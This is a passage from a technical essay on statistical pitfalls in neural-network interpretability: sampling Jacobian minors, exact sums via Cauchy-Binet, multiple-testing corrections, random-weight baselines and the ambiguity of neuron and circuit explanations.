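Theory can reduce the number of candidates, for example by giving a reason to start from the input. But the Kolmogorov-Arnold proof concerns one hidden layer, and does not indicate which part of a 32-block model should correspond to the inner map. A search limited to the places where the theory predicts concentration also can't show that the concentration occurs elsewhere instead.

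Another strategy is to start with a coarse measurement and look more closely where the signal is strong. The participation ratio for size 1 needs only the entries of the Jacobian, but in Freedman and Mulligan's experiments a search based on it would have selected the networks that had learned essentially nothing, because networks trained on random values were more concentrated at size 1 than the xor networks. At size 2 the order was already correct, and this is the largest size for which a complete count in a wide layer is conceivable.

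Skipping layers is risky for a different reason. Reading the residual stream after every fourth block would leave 9 places and 36 pairs. But concentration does not compose, so a signal that is weak across four blocks can still be strong within them.

The third option is to use a substitute for the minors that takes less compute, such as the number of flat neurons. Flat neurons accounted for most of the zero minors in Freedman and Mulligan's networks, but they could not explain much of the concentration when Fernández and colleagues repeated the experiment. A substitute that works in one setup can therefore miss most of the effect in another, even on the same task.

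Researchers could test all three strategies on a deep, narrow network. A network with eight hidden layers of 32 neurons has 28 pairs of hidden layers, each with about 25 million size-3 minors. That makes roughly 700 million minors per data point, which an ordinary computer can compute in full. Researchers could use the complete results to see where the concentration is, then check whether each strategy finds the same places. Strategies that miss them would be poor choices for a large model, and the rest would still need checking at greater widths, where a larger search also brings more chances of a false finding.

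## Estimating concentration from a sample of minors

In a wide layer, a concentration score has to be estimated from a sample of the minors. The procedure Vanherreweghe and colleagues used for their digit classifiers shows how this can go wrong.

### How the digit study draws its sample

The widest digit classifier has 256 neurons in its first hidden layer and 784 input pixels. There are 256·255·254/6 = 2,763,520 groups of three neurons and 784·783·782/6 = 80,007,984 groups of three pixels. Multiplying the two gives about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ minors of size 3.

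The researchers compute the whole Jacobian, so they have every minor of size 1. For larger sizes they draw up to 10,000 groups of neurons and up to 10,000 groups of pixels. If they combine every group of neurons with every group of pixels, as their description suggests, they get 100 million minors of size 3, or about one in 2.2 million. The share of neuron groups that the sample covers depends strongly on the width of the network:

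| Neurons | Pairs of neurons | Share drawn | Groups of three | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,016 | all | 41,664 | 24% |
| 128 | 8,128 | all | 341,376 | 2.9% |
| 256 | 32,640 | 31% | 2,763,520 | 0.36% |

The 100 million minors in the sample are not independent draws, so they are less informative than their number suggests. They form a grid in which each group of neurons appears 10,000 times, once with each group of pixels. Suppose all the large minors belong to a single group of three neurons, one of the patterns Freedman recommended looking for. That group has 80 million minors, so 100 million independent draws would include about 36 of them. The grid has a 99.6% chance of missing the group entirely, but if it contains the group, it includes 10,000 of its minors.

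The same effect limits the precision of any average over the grid. With r groups of neurons and c groups of pixels, the variance of the average is approximately

V_neurons/r + V_pixels/c + V_rest/(rc)

The first term comes from differences between groups of neurons, the second from differences between groups of pixels, and the third from variation that neither explains. Only the third shrinks with the total number of minors. If the typical size of a minor varies between groups of neurons by as much as its average, sampling 10,000 groups of neurons leaves an error of about 1%, however many groups of pixels we add. Flat neurons make such differences likely. Drawing a new group of neurons and a new group of pixels for each minor would avoid this problem without computing more determinants.

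Vanherreweghe and colleagues fix the sampling seed at 42, which lets them compare a trained network with its untrained copy on the same groups. The fixed seed also means that their five training runs probably share the same groups of pixels. Neuron 17 in one run does not correspond to neuron 17 in another, so the spread between runs includes the error from sampling neurons. But pixels keep their positions across runs, so an unlucky choice of pixels would affect all five runs alike and would not show up in the error bars.

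### Rare large minors

Even with independent draws, a small sample can also give a poor estimate of the participation ratio, because a few very large minors can dominate the sum of squares and the sample will usually miss them.

Consider a Jacobian with a million minors, of which ten have size 1,000 and the rest have size 1. These numbers are for illustration and do not describe any trained network. The sum of the absolute values is 1,009,990 and the sum of the squares is 10,999,990, so the participation ratio is

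1,009,990 / √10,999,990 ≈ 304.5

out of a possible 1,000. Now draw 10,000 minors at random. Each large minor has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the sample misses all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. It then consists entirely of ones, and its participation ratio is 100 out of a possible 100, which means no concentration at all. About 9% of samples contain exactly one large minor. Their ratio is 10,999/√1,009,999, or about 10.9 out of 100, which suggests far more concentration than there is.

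Rescaling does not help, because the order-2 Rényi score of the full set is 0.17, while the two kinds of sample score 0 and 0.48. Averaging over many samples doesn't help either, because the average ratio settles at about 91% of the maximum, while the true ratio is 30%. We would need to draw about a quarter of the million minors to have a 95% chance of including even one of the ten large ones.

In Fernández and colleagues' trained 32-neuron xor networks, a single size-3 minor typically carried about an eighth of the total. A 1% sample of the minors would miss it 99% of the time.

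Freedman and Mulligan used the mean excess function to examine the largest minors in their xor networks. This function gives the average amount by which values above a threshold exceed it. It is constant for an exponential distribution and rises with the threshold for distributions with heavier tails, such as power laws. For minors of size 1, the tails were lighter than exponential. For sizes 2 and 3, they were heavy before training and became heavier during it, although no single law described them. Sampling is therefore least reliable for larger minors in trained networks, where the small-scale studies found the strongest effects.

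Neuroscientists have a similar difficulty with a related statistic. They often measure the dimensionality of a population's activity by the squared sum of the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, divided by the sum of their squares. (This is also called the participation ratio, and it is the square of the ratio used here, applied to eigenvalues instead of minors.) Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that it comes out too low when researchers record only some of the neurons and present only some of the stimuli. Under simplifying assumptions, the measured value γ′ relates to the true value γ by

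1/γ′ ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

where P is the number of stimuli and Q the number of neurons. With 200 stimuli and 100 neurons, a true dimensionality of 50 would appear as about 29.

Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the sums where the same stimulus or neuron occurs twice. They correct the numerator and denominator separately by averaging only over terms with distinct indices. In Llama 3, the uncorrected estimate from a tenth of the 483 test sentences was much too low, but it preserved the overall rise and fall of dimensionality from layer to layer. A biased estimate can therefore be useful for comparing layers if the bias affects them similarly. We can't assume the bias is similar for minors, because training changes how heavy the tails of their distribution are. The numerator and denominator can still be treated separately for minors, and the denominator doesn't need to be estimated.

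### Computing the sum of squares exactly

The exact sum of squares follows from the Cauchy-Binet formula. Take a group I of k rows of the Jacobian J, and let J_I be the matrix of those rows. Applying the formula to J_I and its transpose gives

det(J_I J_Iᵀ) = Σ_K (det J_{I,K})²

where K runs over all groups of k columns. A single k-by-k determinant thus replaces the sum of squares over a whole row of the minor matrix. Adding up these determinants over all groups of rows gives the sum of all squared minors. Deshpande and Rademacher (2010), in *Efficient volume sampling for row/column subset selection*, state the result in terms of the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the matrix:

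Σ_I det(J_I J_Iᵀ) = Σ σ²_{i₁} · … · σ²_{i_k}, with i₁ < … < i_k

The right-hand side is called an elementary symmetric polynomial.

The Jacobian with rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) provides a check. Its size-2 minors are 2, 1 and −2, and their squares add up to 9. The matrix JᵀJ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 5), and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values, (7 + √13)/2 and (7 − √13)/2. Two eigenvalues give only one product, (49 − 13)/4 = 9, which matches the sum of the squared minors. For size 1, the squared entries add up to 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7, which is also the sum of the eigenvalues.

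For the widest digit classifier, this replaces 2.2 × 10¹⁴ minors with 256 singular values. A computer can process them one at a time, keeping a running total for each minor size. For each new singular value, it multiplies the square by the old total for size k − 1 and adds the product to the total for size k. All the terms are positive, so no digits are lost through subtraction. Vanherreweghe and colleagues already had the full Jacobians, so they could have computed the exact sum of squares with little extra computation.

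In a large model, even the full Jacobian may take too much computation. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) surveys methods that need only the products of a matrix with random vectors, and automatic differentiation can compute these products for a Jacobian. The methods give unbiased estimates of a matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, but often to only a few digits. The sum of squared 2×2 minors of a Jacobian J is (t₁² − t₂)/2, where t₁ is the trace of JJᵀ and t₂ is the trace of its square. When one singular value dominates, t₁² and t₂ are nearly equal, and a few digits may not be enough to determine their difference.

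### Sampling only the absolute values

With the sum of squares known, only the sum of absolute values needs a sample. The natural estimate is the average absolute minor in the sample multiplied by the number of minors. In the example with a million minors, this makes the estimates much better:

| | Share of samples | Ratio within the sample | Ratio with exact sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large minor | 90% | 100 out of 100 | 301.5 out of 1,000 |
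| One large minor | 9% | 10.9 out of 100 | 331.6 out of 1,000 |
| True value | | | 304.5 out of 1,000 |

The ten large minors contribute 91% of the sum of squares but only 1% of the sum of absolute values, so missing them now has little effect on the estimate. The estimate is also unbiased, since its numerator is unbiased and its denominator is exact. Its standard error is about 3%.

The general formula for n independent uniform draws from N minors with participation ratio PR is

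relative standard error = √((N/PR² − 1)/n)

PR² is the effective number of minors, so N/PR² is large when the minors are concentrated. In the example this ratio is 10.8, so 10,000 draws give a relative standard error of √(9.8/10,000) ≈ 3.1%.

This remedy is only partial because the error grows with the concentration we are trying to measure. Before training, the 32-neuron xor networks had an average size-3 ratio of 42.17. At a data point with that ratio, reducing the error to 3% would take about 1,400 of the 4,960 minors, drawn without repetition. After training, the average ratio was 4.94, and a data point with that ratio would need about 4,850 minors for the same accuracy.

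Comparing a sample with the exact sum of squares can also show that the sample missed large minors. If all 10,000 sampled minors are ones, the usual error estimate is zero because it is based on the spread within the sample. But scaling up the sample's sum of squares gives 1,000,000, while the exact value is 10,999,990, so minors outside the sample account for most of the total. Using the exact value in the error formula gives an error of about 3% instead of zero. Studies that sample minors could report this comparison routinely.

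### Drawing large minors more often

Another approach is to draw each minor with a probability proportional to its square. In the example, 91% of such draws would pick one of the ten large minors, and finding all ten would take about 32 draws on average.

The Cauchy-Binet formula makes this possible without a list of the minors:

1. Choose a group of neurons I with probability proportional to det(J_I J_Iᵀ).
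2. Within those rows, choose a group of inputs K with probability proportional to (det J_{I,K})².

The determinant from the first step cancels in the second, so the overall probability of drawing each minor is its square divided by the sum of the squares of all minors. In the widest digit classifier, the first step requires 2.8 million three-by-three determinants per data point, which an ordinary computer can handle. These determinants also show directly whether some groups of neurons have much larger minors than others, which the grid would probably miss.

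In wider layers, even the groups of neurons become too numerous to list. Deshpande and Rademacher give an algorithm for the first step, volume sampling, that doesn't require listing them. It chooses one row at a time, with probabilities that account for every way of completing the group. After each choice, it subtracts from each remaining row its component along the chosen row. This works because the squared volume of a group equals the squared volume of the rows chosen so far times the squared volume of what is left of the others. The running time is polynomial in the matrix size.

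Volume sampling is a determinantal point process, a random choice of items in which determinants set the probability of each combination. Dereziński and Mahoney (2020), in *Determinantal Point Processes in Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, consider that such methods take only moderately more computation than the standard randomized ones.

Sampling is feasible even though finding the group with the largest volume is NP-hard, as Deshpande and Rademacher point out. It finds large minors only when they make up a substantial share of the sum of squares. One minor of size 1,000 among 2.2 × 10¹⁴ minors of size 1 would account for less than a hundred-millionth of that sum, so in practice we would never draw it.

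Sampling by squares also doesn't reduce the error in the sum of absolute values. To correct for the unequal probabilities, each drawn minor m has to count as Q/|m|, where Q is the sum of squares. Under uniform sampling it counts as N|m|. Both quantities average to the sum we want and have a mean square of NQ, so their standard errors are identical if no minor is zero. Uniform sampling rarely draws the large minors. Sampling by squares draws them more often, but it rarely draws the small ones, which make up 99% of the absolute sum in the example, and each small one it draws counts as 11 million.

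A mixture of the two does better. Suppose we toss a coin before each draw to decide which method to use, and divide the absolute value of each drawn minor by its average probability under the two methods. The relative standard error is then at most

√((√N/PR − 1)/n)

In the example, the actual error falls from 3.1% to 0.9%. The benefit increases with concentration. If the widest digit classifier had a size-3 participation ratio of 1,000, equivalent to a million equal minors, getting the error down to 3% would take about 250 billion uniform draws but at most 17 million mixed draws. This bound follows from elementary algebra, but nobody appears to have tried the method on Jacobian minors.

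### Measuring alignment with the neuron axes

Rotating the hidden space leaves the exact sum of squares unchanged, so it changes the participation ratio only through the sum of absolute values. We can therefore measure alignment by dividing the sum of absolute values after rotation by the sum before it. Any difference between the sampled sums of squares before and after rotation is sampling error, which gives another check on the sample.

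Freedman and Mulligan's rotation ratio instead uses the largest minor, which is much harder to estimate. The largest minor in a sample can be smaller than the true largest but never larger. This error is worst before the rotation, when the largest minors are rare, so a sample tends to understate alignment. In the example, if a rotation made all the minors equal, each would have size 3.3, and the true ratio would be about 300. But nine samples in ten would contain only minors of size 1 before the rotation and would give a ratio of 0.3, which looks like the opposite of alignment.

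The digit study may have run into this problem. Its printed formula for the rotation ratio compares participation ratios, but Vanherreweghe and colleagues attribute the measure's high variance to "max-sampling effects", which suggests they used the largest minor. They also report that the large error bars for one set of networks came from a single training run with exceptionally high values. A sample that happened to include a rare large minor would produce this pattern, but the network might also really have been different. Resampling minors from the same network would distinguish between these explanations. Vanherreweghe and colleagues recommend the rotation ratio only as secondary confirmation.

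### Which findings depend on the sampling

The xor results have no error from this source, because with three inputs every minor can be computed. The same is true of the digit study's results for size 1.

Sampling is also reliable for common patterns. If a quarter of the 256 neurons were flat for some image, 58% of the groups of three would contain at least one flat neuron, and 10,000 random groups would estimate that share to within about half a percentage point. The digit study's version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence compares histograms of the minors before and after training. Rare large minors hardly affect a histogram, so a sample measures the change in typical minors fairly well.

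The finding that training increases concentration in the digit classifiers probably holds too. A sample that misses the large minors makes a network look less concentrated, and samples are more likely to miss them in the trained network than in its untrained copy because training makes the tails heavier. Sampling would therefore usually hide part of the increase. A sample occasionally overstates the increase, but this is unlikely to happen consistently across five runs, three widths and hundreds of images unless the shared choice of pixels causes it.

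The exact size of the increase is less certain, and so are comparisons between networks. For minors of size 2, the sample grows from about 20 million in the narrowest digit classifier to 100 million in the widest. A larger sample is more likely to contain rare large minors, which could make wider networks look more concentrated. Sample size can't fully explain the trend with width, though, because Vanherreweghe and colleagues also describe it for size 1, where they did not sample. They found a stronger effect at size 2 than at size 1. This compares an estimate with an exact value, but sampling probably understates the effect at size 2.

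Researchers could measure these errors without training new networks. Fernández and colleagues have published the weights of their xor networks after every pass through the data, together with all the exact scores. Applying each sampling method to those networks would show how far its estimates are from the true values, and whether the error changes as the minors become more concentrated.

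## False findings from looking in many places

A transformer with 528 layer pairs offers many chances to find concentrated minors by accident. If a researcher tests every pair at three minor sizes with four measures (zero rows, the participation ratio, the random rotation ratio and column divergence), that makes 528 · 3 · 4 = 6,336 tests. At a 5% threshold, about 317 of them would be positive even if there were no effect. If the tests were independent, the smallest p-value would be about 0.00016 on average. A reader who saw only that result, with a plausible explanation for its layer pair, would probably believe it.

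False findings can arise without anyone cheating. A researcher notices a striking layer pair in the results, picks the measure and cutoff that show it most clearly, and writes up that combination.

The choice of cutoff alone can change the conclusion. At Freedman and Mulligan's loosest cutoff, dependent zeros among groups of three neurons were equally common in the xor and linear networks. At the strictest, they were about ten times as common in the xor networks (0.143%) as in the linear ones (0.014%). Freedman and Mulligan published the results for all three cutoffs, so readers can see that the comparison depends on the cutoff.

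### How correlation changes the count

The 6,336 tests are not independent, because layer pairs share layers and the measures overlap. This doesn't change the expected number of false positives, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not its terms are related. But it does change how far the number varies from one search to the next. If N tests each pass with probability p, and the outcomes of two tests have an average correlation of r, the variance of the count is

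N·p·(1 − p)·(1 + (N − 1)·r)

A large number of positive results is weak evidence unless we know how strongly the tests are correlated. If the tests are independent, the number of positive results has a standard deviation of about 17, and 700 would be overwhelming evidence of a real effect. With a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation is about 437, and 700 would be unremarkable. If all the tests agree, 95% of searches find nothing and 5% find 6,336 positive results.

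### Corrections and held-out confirmation

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/6,336, or about 0.000008, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5% no matter how the tests are correlated. But the correction misses many real effects, especially when the tests overlap.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05·k/6,336, and accepts the findings with the k smallest p-values. This limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5% if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

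Both corrections need valid p-values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistics, recommends getting them by applying the same analysis to B networks with randomized weights:

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099. Passing the Bonferroni threshold would take at least 126,719 randomized networks. A better approach is to repeat the entire search, including any choice of cutoff, in each randomized network and record its most extreme result on a common scale. The researcher then compares the trained network's most extreme result with those from the randomized networks. The whole search counts as one test, the correlations affect the trained and randomized networks' results equally, and 19 randomized networks are enough to reach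 a p-value of 0.05.

Another way to avoid the problem is held-out confirmation, in which the researcher searches freely in some networks, fixes the layer pair, minor size, measure and cutoff, and tests only that combination in other networks. If all 317 false findings from the first search were retested this way, about 16 would pass the second round and about one would pass a third. The second round also gives a fairer estimate of effect size, because the results that stand out in a large search tend to be exaggerated by chance.

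The second round needs new networks as well as new inputs, because an accident of one network's weights will show up again whenever we run that network.

### Millions of minors from a handful of networks

Freedman and Mulligan write that because their datasets are very large, "even small shifts in our observables cannot be due to chance". This is a reasonable claim about whether these particular networks changed during training, but it doesn't show that other networks would change in the same way.

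Across the 1,000 examples, the four xor networks with 32 neurons each have about 20 million minors of size 3, but all the minors in one network come from the same 96 weights, 32 biases and training run. If only 1% of the variance among minors lies between networks, the 20 million minors estimate the average over all such networks no more precisely than 400 independent minors would. A test that treated every minor as independent would give a p-value that is far too small.

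The main result still holds when we count networks instead. The 40% fall in the xor networks' size-3 participation ratio is more than seven times the standard deviation among the trained networks. The 3% fall at size 1 is less certain, because a t-test on four networks before and after training gives a p-value of about 0.14. Comparing each network with its own starting point might be more sensitive, but we would need the values for each network.

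Without assumptions about how the values are distributed, four networks provide very little evidence. If training had no systematic effect, all four would still move in the predicted direction one time in 16, and five networks would all do so one time in 32. Passing the Bonferroni threshold for 6,336 tests without such assumptions would require 17 networks, all moving in that direction.

The digit classifiers raise the same issue. Vanherreweghe and colleagues compared parts of the image on 50 test images, but they had only five networks for each width and training procedure. Selective reporting probably doesn't explain their main result, because they plot all 72 combinations of three widths, two layers, two minor sizes, three measures and two training procedures, and report that the trained networks were consistently above the baseline. However, all 72 combinations come from the same 30 networks,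 so they are not independent confirmations.

A large model is often trained only once, so testing it on more inputs can strengthen a claim about that model but not a claim about what training does in general.

### Structure in networks that learned nothing

The "dead salmon" in the position paper's title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. When they did not correct for multiple tests, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

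*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this with BERT, an early language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. The paper ran 300 film reviews through the randomized model and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Several combinations of layer and direction passed the 5% threshold. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove these results.

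A correction doesn't help when the structure is real but training did not create it. In a second experiment, a simple classifier called a probe was used to predict the sentiment of 1,000 reviews from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomized copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and remains after passing through random layers.

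A third experiment used Pythia with 160 million parameters to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last randomized block. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than this baseline, so the test can confirm a learned structure as well as reject one.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate method, which uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope these features correspond to concepts in the model. To check this automatically, they have a language model write an explanation of a feature and then use it to judge which tokens activate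 the feature.

"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to ones trained on several randomized versions of each model. In a control, every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, so no token had a consistent meaning. In many settings, explanations of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the randomized models as for the trained ones, while the control scored near chance.

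The randomized versions of the smallest models had relatively low scores, but the gap between randomized and trained models narrowed as the models grew. Earlier researchers had found that the scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. A measure can therefore pass this check in a small network and fail it in a large one, so researchers need to repeat the baseline at every size.

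The trained and randomized models' features differed in complexity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while features in the randomized models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. They conclude that the usual scores don't measure how abstract a feature is, but they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing.

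### Nonsense categories with the same geometry

A dispute about the geometry of concepts shows how much a finding can depend on the control. A prize-winning study of Google's language model Gemma assigned a vector to each concept, based on the unembedding vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens. It reported that hierarchies appear as right angles. For example, the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors is perpendicular to the "animal" vector. The study also reported that the members of a category form the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a polygon.

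In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects, and found similar right angles and polytopes. They also found them after replacing the unembedding vectors with untrained ones.

They give two reasons to expect near-perpendicular vectors by default. First, the original method begins with a whitening transformation, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and pushes them toward right angles. Second, the space has 2,048 dimensions, where the cosine of the angle between two random vectors is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

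One of the original researchers replied in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, and agreed that the first experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The team had since added several:

- When they replaced a concept's parent with a random one, the right angles disappeared, so high dimension alone doesn't produce them.
- When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the right angles remained. The words under "mammal" were still a subset of those under "animal", and this overlap is enough to produce them.
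- When they also estimated each concept from a separately drawn sample of words, which breaks the overlap, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

The reply also disputes a plot in which the opposites joy and sadness seemed perpendicular. The critics had not estimated a vector for joy. Estimating one gave a cosine of 0.68 between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy".

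The critique was right about the original evidence, but the last control is good evidence that the right angles in real hierarchies depend on meaning. The polytopes have less support, because the reply's arguments for them are mainly theoretical.

### One network, many explanations

Even a structure that passes every control may have more than one explanation. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate fits the evidence and meets the rules for judging explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to check nearly every candidate.

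Researchers studied a network that computed the exclusive-or of two binary inputs with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its output perfectly. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and intervened on neurons to find ones that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

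As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the larger circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline leveled off after four gates.

They also trained a larger network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Each of these can be combined with all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least as many.

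These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and some circuits may differ only by a harmless extra neuron. They also discuss the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network. But in their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

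*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of why simplicity can't always decide between explanations. Two neurons, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either neuron is on. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, so "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" fit equally well and are equally simple. Forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, which shows that A matters, and the same test works for B. Only the explanation that includes both neurons passes both tests.

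The participation ratio doesn't have this problem, because a network and an input determine its value exactly. The problem arises when we explain the value, because flat neurons, near-dead neurons and unequal weights can all lower it. Saying that a group of neurons is forming a concept is an even stronger claim. We need interventions or baselines that can distinguish between these explanations.

### What each baseline can rule out

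| Baseline | What it preserves | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | Architecture and initialization scheme | The pattern is there before training |
| Retraining on shuffled labels | Inputs, label values and training procedure | Training produces the pattern even when there is no rule to learn |
| Rotated basis | Singular values | The pattern doesn't depend on the neuron axes |
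| Weights shuffled within a layer | The values of the weights | The sizes of the weights produce the pattern, however they are arranged |

Apart from what it has learned, a trained network usually differs from an untrained one in the overall size of its weights, and larger weights push more neurons into the flat part of the activation function. Heap and colleagues therefore used two kinds of random network, one with the model's actual starting weights and one with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The second kind resembled the trained models more closely on several measures. Measuring minors in a random network with weights of the trained size would show how much of their concentration comes from weight growth alone.

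Shuffling labels can test different things depending on whether it happens before or after a method is fitted. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a method for predicting a word's parent category had an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.84 in four models, and below 0.02 when the test words were given wrong parents. But the method had been fitted to the correct labels. If it gives one answer per word and is right 84% of the time, it can match wrong labels at most 16% of the time, so most of the drop was guaranteed. Refitting the method to shuffled labels would be more informative, because it would show whether the method can find a hierarchy even in arbitrary labels.

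The extent of the shuffling also matters. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) shuffles vectors across the whole vocabulary to test whether it matters which words are in a hierarchy, and shuffles them within one hierarchy to test whether their arrangement matters.

Minor concentration is calculated without labels, so a shuffled-label baseline requires retraining the network on shuffled labels. Freedman and Mulligan's random target is close to this baseline, but it also changes the distribution of the target values. Shuffling the xor values among the inputs would preserve that distribution. A network trained on shuffled values may still develop structure, since their full-batch networks developed KA geometry on random values.

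Rotation tests are quick because they require no retraining. They show whether a pattern depends on the neuron axes, but not whether training caused it, since untrained networks can also have high rotation ratios.

No published work on minors seems to shuffle weights within layers. Heap and colleagues used a similar method, matched random weights, but these follow a bell curve, so they lose any unusually large or small values that training produced. A true shuffle keeps every value. Shuffling the whole matrix removes near-dead neurons by spreading their tiny weights across the layer, while shuffling only within each neuron's own weights keeps those neurons.

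The second form would be especially useful for the xor networks. If the three inputs are independent and have the same distribution, reordering a neuron's weights doesn't change how often it is flat. The shuffled network would have the same near-dead neurons, weight sizes and share of flat responses for each neuron. Any concentration found in the original network but not in the shuffled one would have to come from how the neurons' weights are arranged relative to one another. That would help explain the two xor experiments' conflicting results about the mechanism.

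### When exploration is legitimate

Nobody can specify a precise hypothesis about a 32-block transformer before looking at one, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, from these demands.

The reply is sound, but the label "exploratory" doesn't make a result more likely to be true. It limits the claim to saying that this layer pair deserves a test. Readers also need to know how many layer pairs, sizes, measures and cutoffs the researchers tried, including those that showed nothing. Without those counts, they can't tell whether a p-value of 0.0002 is surprising.

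*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) gives an example of the confirmatory step. Richards measured holonomy, which is how much a pair of directions rotates when carried around a small loop, in Gemma 2's activation space. Richards predicted more rotation in planes defined by two active sparse autoencoder features than in planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. Before looking at the data, Richards fixed the set of 2,340 measurements, the analysis and the rules for judging the prediction.

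The result was the opposite of the prediction, with about 25% less rotation in the active planes. If Richards had chosen the hypothesis after seeing the data, the same result could have looked like a discovery. The study covers one model and one pair of adjacent layers, so it is weak evidence about other models, and Richards does not settle on a cause.

Researchers who find concentrated minors in a large model that was trained only once can't confirm the finding on a second training run. They can test a different model, but a failure there would be ambiguous because the original finding may have been false, or it may have been true but not carried over. Researchers can separate these two cases in model families with several training seeds at each size, such as the smaller Pythia models, by confirming a finding in new seeds of the same model before looking for it at another size.

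## Sampling inputs that cannot be exhausted

If a finding holds in new training runs, it doesn't depend on one network's starting weights. It may still depend on the inputs used to measure it, especially if they are the same for every run.

In the xor experiments, the inputs fill a cube whose sides run from −1 to 1. A thousand evenly spaced points in this cube are 0.2 apart, or ten per full cycle of the target function. Covering the 784 pixels of a digit image at the same spacing would take 10⁷⁸⁴ points. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁶⁰¹ possible inputs of 128 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but nobody could list the meaningful ones either.

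Researchers therefore have to work with a sample, which can mislead them in four ways. The corpus (the collection of texts they draw from) may not represent the model's actual use. The sample may miss rare inputs. Researchers may look only at the most striking examples. Or they may average over many inputs and get a result that describes none of them. A larger sample is less likely to miss rare inputs, but it does little to fix the other three problems.

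### One neuron with three meanings

Researchers often guess what a neuron represents by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used this method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, with 624,712 sentences from four corpora (Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels). For each neuron they examined in BERT's final layer, they read the ten sentences from a corpus that activated it most.

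For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had a convincing explanation of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

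Annotators looked for patterns in the top sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and in 29 random sets of sentences. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. With so few neurons and directions, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points.

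Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations. Each corpus occupies a separate region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest in any direction are therefore often neighbors with something in common, and they differ from one corpus to another. Annotators also differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns.

Some directions do seem to have a meaning that holds across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given token became steadily more or less common from group to group. In each corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed it in all four. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of pairs in a single corpus, and in far fewer across all four.

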